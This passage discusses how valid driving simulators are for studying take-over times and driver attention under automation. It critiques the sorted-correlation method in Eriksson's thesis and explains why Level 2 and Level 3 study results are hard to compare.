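A simulator has absolute validity if it matches the size of an effect on the road, and relative validity if it matches the direction. *Beyond Basics* gives the example of testing sober and drunk drivers in a simulator and on the road. Even if everyone drives faster in the simulator, it has relative validity if alcohol changes driving in a similar way in both.

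Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (University of Southampton, 2017), compared how long drivers take to switch between manual and automated driving in a simulator and on the road. Twenty-six people drove a simulator built around a Jaguar, and 12 others drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to take control or said that automation was available. Drivers faced no emergency or deadline and were to respond only when they felt it was safe.

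| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control, median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Taking control, slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Switching automation on, median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Drivers took control about a third faster on the road, so the simulator did not have absolute validity for this task. Eriksson attributes the difference mainly to the setting, for example to drivers feeling more at risk in real traffic. But the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen in the centre console, while the Tesla drivers could use a stalk, the brake or the steering wheel. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training and used driver assistance before. These differences could account for much of the gap.

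Eriksson argues that the simulator has relative validity because simulator and road times correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.97 for taking control). But he sorted each set from fastest to slowest before correlating them, which makes almost any two sets of response times correlate strongly. Suppose five simulator drivers take 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 seconds, and the matching road drivers take 5, 9, 2, 3.5 and 3 seconds. The correlation is −0.46 before sorting and above 0.99 after. Eriksson's result shows that the times are distributed similarly in both settings, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow.

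A test of relative validity would have to change the same thing in the simulator and on the road. Reading a magazine added about 1.5 seconds to the time drivers took to take control in the simulator, but no one did this in the Tesla on the road. The only comparison available in both settings is between taking control and switching the automation on. Taking control was slower in the simulator but slightly faster on the road. Eriksson did not test this difference, and the different controls could explain it.

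Comparisons of manual driving in simulators and on the road are also mixed. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that compared a simulator directly with a real car. In about half, the simulator achieved absolute or relative validity, and in a third it achieved neither. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid, so a moving cabin does not guarantee that results will apply to the road.

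These proportions are hard to apply to attention under automation because the studies mostly measured things like speed, lane position and driving errors. Robbins, Allen and Chapman, in *Comparing drivers' visual attention at Junctions in Real and Simulated Environments*, likewise note that many validation studies used simple tasks and basic vehicle control. The standard for absolute validity can also be too easy to meet. Researchers often accept that a simulator has absolute validity when they find no significant difference between simulator and road, but a small study may miss even a large difference.

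In the meta-analysis's indirect comparison of gaze at Level 2, the increase in looking away did not differ significantly between simulators and roads. However, only six of the 17 samples came from the road, so the test could have missed a considerable difference. Average engagement in non-driving tasks increased in both settings, but the increase was statistically significant only in simulators. In the brain-response experiments, the direction of the effect differed between the Dutch simulator and the German test track.

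Simulator results are therefore more useful for finding out whether something affects drivers than for setting time limits. If holding a phone slows take-overs in a simulator, it probably does on the road too, because the driver has to put the phone down in both. Road tests with the same controls that owners will use are needed to determine how many extra seconds a car should allow.

### Why Level 2 and Level 3 results are hard to compare

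Researchers do not always agree on which level a study tested. Vasta and Biondi list Banks and Stanton's 2016 road experiment as Level 2, while Figalová and colleagues cite it as evidence about Level 3. The meta-analysis also lists an experiment by Dogan and colleagues as Level 2, although that paper's title describes conditional (Level 3) automation. In Eriksson's thesis, drivers were responsible for the car throughout, as at Level 2, but the thesis calls the car "highly automated" and uses a request to take control, which is typical of Level 3. What researchers told participants is a better guide to the level tested than the label.

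Direct evidence is scarce. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies of Level 3 alone, partly because they found only one road experiment that compared it with manual driving. Meta-analyses of Level 3 mostly address other questions. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance* examines which tasks delay a take-over, and *Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance and task modality* (Coyne, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) examines how such tasks affect the body. Shahini and Zahabi (2022) pooled 45 studies across levels of automation and concluded that drivers handled critical incidents more safely in manual driving than with partial or high automation. However, comparing averages from different studies mixes the effect of the automation level with the effects of other differences between the studies.

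The added task is probably the biggest of these differences. Level 3 experiments often give drivers a phone or a film, while Level 2 experiments often give them nothing. Suppose drivers look away 30% of the time in a typical Level 2 experiment and 60% in a typical Level 3 one:

| | No phone | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Must supervise (Level 2) | 30% | unknown |
| May look away (Level 3) | unknown | 60% |

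The phone would explain most of the gap if Level 2 drivers with a phone looked away 55% of the time, but the permission to look away would explain most of it if they did so 35% of the time. Vasta and Biondi avoided this problem for Level 2 by excluding experiments that offered a task only in the automated drive, but that kind of rule can't help when comparing separate sets of studies.

Drivers' experience is another obstacle, because Level 2 studies include owners with months of practice, while nearly all Level 3 participants are new to the technology. Naujoks and others found in 2016 that only drivers experienced with Level 2 did more non-driving tasks when the automation was on. If practice has the same effect at Level 3, experiments with newcomers underestimate how much owners would look away from the road.

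Short drives can also hide differences that take time to develop. In a simulator experiment by Saxby and others, people rated manual and automated driving as equally demanding after 10 or 30 minutes, and rated automated driving as less demanding only after 50 minutes. Zhang and others found slower reactions at Level 2 only after 40 minutes. Comparing ten minutes at Level 3 with an hour at Level 2 could therefore reverse how the two levels appear to rank.

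Filling in the whole table would take an experiment in which the same people drive at both levels, with and without a phone, for about an hour each time. Researchers could hardly ask Level 2 drivers to use a phone on a public motorway, so the experiment would need a simulator or a test track. Figalová and colleagues tested both levels but did not compare how much drivers looked away.
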